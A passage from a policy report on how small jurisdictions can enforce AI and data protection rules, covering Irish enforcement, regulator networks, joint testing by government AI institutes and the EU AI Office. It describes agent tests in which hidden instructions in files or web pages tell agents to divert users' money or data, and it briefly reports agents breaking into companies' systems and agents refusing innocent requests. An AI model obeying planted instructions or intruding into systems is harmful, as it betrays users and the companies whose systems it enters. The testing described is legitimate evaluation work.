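In 2021 the data protection authority of Hamburg, a city of under two million people, had used the same procedure to ban Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The Board refused to extend the ban because Hamburg had not shown enough evidence of a violation or of urgency, and asked Ireland to investigate. Norway's case was much easier to prove, because Ireland had already found Meta in breach and the EU's top court had just ruled on the main legal question. The emergency procedure seems better suited to enforcing an existing finding than to proving a new one about an AI model within three months.

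### Ireland as a bottleneck

Critics say that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is slow and too lenient. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that other regulators had voted to overrule it in 75% of its decisions in major EU cases, each time demanding tougher action. The commission had proposed a fine of at most €36 million for Facebook's part in the advertising case, but the final fine was €210 million. It had proposed no fine in the case over Meta's data transfers to the United States, which ended in a fine of €1.2 billion.

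Ireland's regulator replied that it had imposed two-thirds of all data protection fines in Europe in 2022, and that it must follow fair procedures if its decisions are to survive in court. Other regulators had forced it to raise some of those fines, which weakens the first point. The Irish regulator also sued the Board for ordering it to investigate Meta's use of data more widely, which is hard to explain by a shortage of staff. It argued that the Board had no power to give that order, and lost in January 2025.

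The record has improved in some respects. Other regulators raised no objection when Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, although the complaint dated from 2018. Ireland can also act quickly. In August 2024 it asked its High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected over the previous three months, and in September it made the commitment permanent. This single Irish application protected people in 30 countries without a fine, but it didn't require X to retrain any model already trained on the posts.

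Critics also worry about the commission's independence. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three heads. She knows how these companies work, which the commission needs, but regulators elsewhere in Europe have to rely on her judgement and had no say in her appointment. This is a problem with the model as much as with Ireland. Companies chose Dublin partly for its taxes and its English-speaking workforce, and Ireland has to regulate the same companies it hosts and taxes.

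New EU procedural rules, which apply from April 2027, give a lead authority 15 months for a normal investigation and up to 12 more for a complex one. The advertising case took about 55 months from complaint to decision, so even the 27-month maximum would be a large improvement. The rules also let regulators settle simple complaints early and require the lead authority to share its view of a case sooner. noyb argues that the extra steps will make the procedure more complicated. Setting a deadline also doesn't give a regulator more staff, and one that is short-staffed may meet it by narrowing its investigations.

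### Whether networks solve the capacity problem

The best argument for networks is that dozens of offices shouldn't each study the same model. In section 2, a contested AI case took one office 2,400 hours. Suppose four such offices receive the same complaint about a company. If they investigate together, they can divide the 750 hours of gathering evidence and reading records, but each spends 150 hours on coordination. If one office leads and its decision has legal effect for all four, it does the full case and spends another 400 hours handling the others' comments, while each of the others spends 100 hours on the draft.

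| Arrangement | Hours for the busiest office | Hours for all four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four separate cases | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| Joint investigation, separate orders | 1,988 | 7,950 |
| One lead authority | 2,800 | 3,100 |

A joint investigation saves only about a sixth of the work, because most of the hours are spent drafting orders, answering objections and defending the orders in court. It saves a larger share of the engineer's time, since evidence and records took up 450 of the engineer's 700 hours. Using a lead authority saves two-thirds of the regulators' combined work, but the lead authority's own workload rises. With 3,000 hours a year for contested cases, it can finish one a year. If 20 large companies have their headquarters in its country, completing one case against each would take it 20 years.

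Joint work also needs compatible laws. Kastlová's later report for the Board, based partly on answers from 18 data protection authorities in Europe and in countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate, found legal barriers to sharing personal or confidential information. Regulators also had trouble using their investigative powers on a foreign colleague's behalf, and had no mechanism for enforcing their decisions in third countries. These authorities had fairly similar laws. The online safety network has a harder job, because terrorist content is among its Dutch members' main concerns, while Fiji deals mostly with harassment and defamation.

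The strong members also have little capacity to spare. The Board had 47 staff and a budget of €8.8 million in 2025. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads its secretariat, said in its annual report that staffing no longer matched its needs, and that she would advise her 2018 self to "start bigger". The Board was a party to 15 cases in the EU's courts that year, including Meta's challenge to the decision that Norway had requested. Most of the 13 cases mentioned in the draft EU budget concern Board decisions that led to €2.5 billion in fines. A company that loses under a shared system can challenge the joint decision in court, and one defeat for the Board could undo the order everywhere.

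Regulators can act together without a treaty, so that a company risks losing several markets at once. In the example in section 8, a company left a market worth €5 million because building a filter would cost it €6 million and the precedent another €2 million. If two countries of that size demanded the same filter, and the company believed both would block it for refusing, it would build the filter, because losing €10 million is worse than spending €8 million. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did something similar when they blocked Grok within days of one another, apparently without any formal arrangement. But each government has to hold to the demand, since a company that regains one of the two markets with a private promise again risks losing only €5 million.

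## Shared testing bodies and central regulators

In most networks, each regulator still does its own testing and makes its own orders. Governments can instead give one of these jobs to a shared body. A shared testing body examines AI systems for several governments and gives them the results, while a central regulator makes and enforces orders on their behalf.

The privacy commissioner in section 1 could have a testing body design the prompts for the image generator, run them and explain the results. This would save much of her engineer's time, but she would still have to show that her law covers the provider, write the order, defend it in court and collect any fine. A central regulator would take over the whole case. She would only have to pass on the resident's complaint, but she could no longer decide whether anyone investigates it.

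### Joint tests by government institutes

The main international group of government testers was founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Like most of the institutes in the network, UK AISI tests models but does not regulate them. The EU's member, the European Commission's AI Office, both tests models and enforces the AI Act's rules on advanced models.

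The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested a model on two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results. The second looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

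The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and simulated the software tools so that nobody could be harmed.

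In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to somebody else. In a third group the user hadn't noticed a risk, such as a password in one of the tweets they asked the agent to post from a file.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, the best results in any category reached about 99%. Agents could fail without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in execution failures.

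The human markers disagreed about what counts as safe. They were unsure whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, or whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous. In doubtful cases, some chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked the task as impossible to assess. Two other models also marked every task. Their verdicts differed from the human ones in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

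Britain, Australia and the AI Office ran a separate set of cybersecurity tests on two open models, and learned more about testing than about the models. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers occurred in 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

Members have not settled some larger questions either. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how much testers should publish, how flexible their report templates should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. Canada's institute has since argued that testers should publish their methods but withhold details that would help people bypass a model's safeguards.

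The network finished its first guide for outside testers in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It doesn't cover agents, efforts to break a model's safeguards, or how to interpret results. The commissioner would need help with the last two, because she wants to know whether users can get a sexual image past the filter and whether that amounts to a breach.

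### Why a shared result may not work as evidence

If a joint test finds that an agent leaks passwords, a small regulator may not know which provider to pursue, because the network did not name the models in its exercise on agents. Confidentiality makes it easier for governments to share results, but a court can't penalise a provider that hasn't been identified.

Testers often depend on a company's permission, too. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. A company that expected its results to be used in a foreign court might stop cooperating, and every government would then know less about its models.

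The legal question may also differ from the one the testers asked. A regulator may have to determine whether the company misled customers about leaks, under a consumer law, or whether it took reasonable precautions, under a privacy law. A pass rate of 46% doesn't establish either. The company's expert would point out that refusals counted as failures and that each model had only one run in each language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

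Seah and colleagues did not design the exercise to be used in court, and wrote that the test results were not its main focus. But a small regulator can use a shared result as a lead. If the testers pass on their prompts in confidence, the regulator's staff can run them on the public product, keep proper records and present the outcome as their own evidence. In section 2's example, reproducing the fault and preserving the evidence took 250 of the 2,400 hours in a contested case. A lead could therefore save at most about a tenth of the total hours, though it could save more than a quarter of the engineer's hours.

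Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate testing support structures to test AI systems and give independent technical advice when national authorities ask. An inspector in Malta could choose the product and the question to suit her case, but she would still have to apply the law to the result and defend her order. The article sets no deadline for the designations and no rule for whose request comes first if several countries ask at once.

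### Why the EU chose a central regulator

The EU gave the AI Office the job of enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A large developer usually offers the same model in Malta and Germany, so 27 national investigations of it would mostly repeat one another. People who can evaluate these models are also scarce, and dividing them among 27 governments would leave some with none.

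Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data protection cases. Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a case against OpenAI doesn't go through Ireland, even though the company has its European headquarters in Dublin.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to do three things:

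1. Demand documents and information from a provider.
2. Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to the source code.
3. Require the provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

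In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Few small regulators could credibly make that threat.

### Staffing the AI Office

The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people. The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025, but most of them did other work.

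Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains why the office had trouble growing. The salaries it advertised, $55,000 to $120,000, are lightly taxed but far below what the leading AI companies pay. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and some took other jobs while waiting months for a decision. UK AISI, which hires people of nearly any nationality, employed about 250 people, around 90 of them in technical roles.

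The AI Office has since filled one important gap by appointing a lead scientific adviser for testing. But The Next Web reported that in May 2026 five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Some reports give the date as 1 September. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing that day, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

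Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had already described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered the Commission's informal questions.

The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not name the developers. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It left out some developers because it had been talking closely with them for months.

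Choosing the companies that had volunteered least was a sensible use of a small staff. Sending a letter takes little work, but somebody now has to judge whether the answers are true. The procedure also gives companies time, because the Commission can fine a company for not replying only after sending a second request. By early December there was no public sign that the AI Office had fined anyone or ordered a change to a model. That is not surprising after 15 weeks, given how long the Commission's case against X took.

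The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on another company's model. The last channel could help the local deployers that small regulators find easiest to reach. An Estonian firm that can't get proper documentation from its American supplier can now complain to Brussels, which has more influence over the supplier than Estonia does.

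### Which regulator handles which product

The EU has since amended the Act to bring some finished products under the AI Office too. In May 2026, Christoph wrote that the draft amendment would give the office sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and over AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission is now drafting the procedure for cases involving AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute commented on it in November in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

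Under this division, the AI Office would oversee ChatGPT and Grok, while Malta's regulators would oversee a Maltese bank's chatbot built on OpenAI's model. National authorities would therefore still oversee most local deployers.

ChatGPT is also large enough for central supervision under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Once it designates a service, the Commission becomes the main supervisor of how that service manages its largest risks and can fine the provider up to 6% of turnover. Without designation, Ireland would supervise OpenAI under that law.

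This division affects who would enforce the law in a case like the image generator's. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The AI Office would probably enforce the ban if the invented provider had trained its own general-purpose model and offered the generator in the EU. If the provider had built an app on somebody else's model, a national authority would have to enforce it, perhaps with only two or three people.

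A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. It is too early to know how well this works, because the rules on high-risk systems were postponed and don't apply yet.

### 27 small teams or one large one

Suppose each of the 27 EU countries has four people working on AI cases, or 108 in all. As in section 2, each person has about 1,000 hours a year for casework. Assume a full examination of one advanced model takes 6,000 hours, and a shared team spends another 50 hours consulting each country.

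| | 27 teams of four | One team of 108 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours available to each team | 4,000 | 108,000 |
| Hours to examine one model | 6,000 | 7,350 |
| Models each team can finish in a year | 0 | 14 |

A small team would need a year and a half to examine one model, and by then the provider would probably have replaced it. If every EU country examined ten models a year on its own, they would need 1,620 people in total, while a shared team could do the same work with 74.

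But the 108 people also have local work to do. If each country receives 100 routine complaints a year and each takes 20 hours, the 2,700 complaints would take 54,000 hours. Ten models and all the complaints would take 127,500 hours, which is 19,500 more than the shared team has. If the team put the models first, it would have to drop 975 complaints. Moving complaints to Brussels would also save little time, because they depend on local facts and arrive in up to 24 languages.

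A better arrangement would keep two people in each country to handle complaints and move the other two to the shared team. The staff could then deal with every complaint and still examine seven models a year. The EU has chosen roughly this arrangement, though with fewer people at the centre. On the same assumptions, the 36 staff in the EU's actual unit could examine four models a year, and 160 staff could examine 21.

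### Using another country's approval

A place with no AI regulator could rely on another government's decision, as small countries often do with medicines. The Caribbean Public Health Agency, for example, recommends medicines to its members after checking that a trusted regulator elsewhere has approved the same product.

Small regulators can seldom copy another regulator's approval of an AI model, because few models receive one. The EU does not license general-purpose models before sale, and developers that sign its voluntary code of practice have only promised to follow it. A small country could instead copy decisions made after release. Its law could require a provider that changes or withdraws a model on the EU AI Office's orders to do the same locally within 30 days.

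Such a law would cost little to run, because an official would mainly have to compare two versions of a product. Complying would also cost the provider little, since it would already have built the fix. But the country would still need a way to compel an unwilling provider, and it would miss any problems the larger regulator had missed. In the exercise on agents, the larger model's pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% depending on the language, so an approval based on tests in one language may be weak evidence of how a model performs in another.

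Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work of the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, has been building a network of peers to advise the islands. It includes Malta's AI coordinator, the leaders of AI Singapore and the team at Digital Isle of Man. She thinks small places can move faster, because Cayman can gather every relevant decision-maker in one room and test an approach within months. That would help Cayman adopt a good rule quickly, but it wouldn't give its Ombudsman any more power over a company in California.

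### What countries give up

If a central regulator is weak, enforcement is weak in every country that depends on it. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have no emergency procedure like the one Norway used against Meta, so a national authority can only ask the Commission to act. A foreign government that wanted to stop enforcement would also need to pressure only one institution.

The EU can withstand a tariff threat better than Malta could alone. National regulators can also still use other laws, such as the data protection law that Italy used against ChatGPT and Ireland used against X. A weak AI Office would therefore leave a serious but partial gap in enforcement.

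Local harms are also likely to get less attention at the centre. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks from general-purpose models: biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. With 36 people, the office has good reason to work on these first, because any of them could hurt far more people than one faulty image generator. But a woman who finds sexual images of herself might have got a quicker answer from a commissioner in her own country. The new ban on systems that generate such images makes her case a legal priority but provides no staff to handle it.

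Small members may also lose influence. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, stated that its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the testing network. Other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, but few can contribute as much. France has its own seat and a share in the EU's, while the other 26 EU countries have only the shared seat. Kenya is the only African member. Deasey-Weinstein cites a 2024 UN report that found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

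The exercise on agents suggests that a member can gain influence by doing some of the work. Singapore, with about six million people, led half of the exercise, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and helped test the models in Kiswahili. But a territory of 89,000 people can't easily spare anyone to do this.

### The proposal from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for stronger international control of the most advanced models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could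 set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's abilities cross an agreed threshold.

The first signatories of the appeal for global AI oversight included leaders of small countries such as Estonia, Iceland, Latvia and Moldova, as well as of Germany, Canada and the European Commission. Four days later, 26 countries supported the appeal, but the United States and China did not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

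The proposed institution would be closer to a testing and monitoring body than a central regulator, because the appeal does not provide for orders or fines. Its power to verify would depend on access to developers, most of which are in the United States and China, and neither country had joined. Nuclear inspectors can enter a power station because its government has agreed to let them in, but the appeal does not oblige governments to admit inspectors. Without American or Chinese support, the institution could still test publicly sold models, and its members could require developers to grant it access before selling to them.

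Small countries might benefit sooner from the request for evaluation in every region than from a treaty, because a government that can't afford to hire an engineer could use a shared laboratory long before states reach an agreement.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Norway will make the safety of advanced AI its main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Those eight countries, with about 34 million people in total, could set up a joint laboratory without waiting for the UN.
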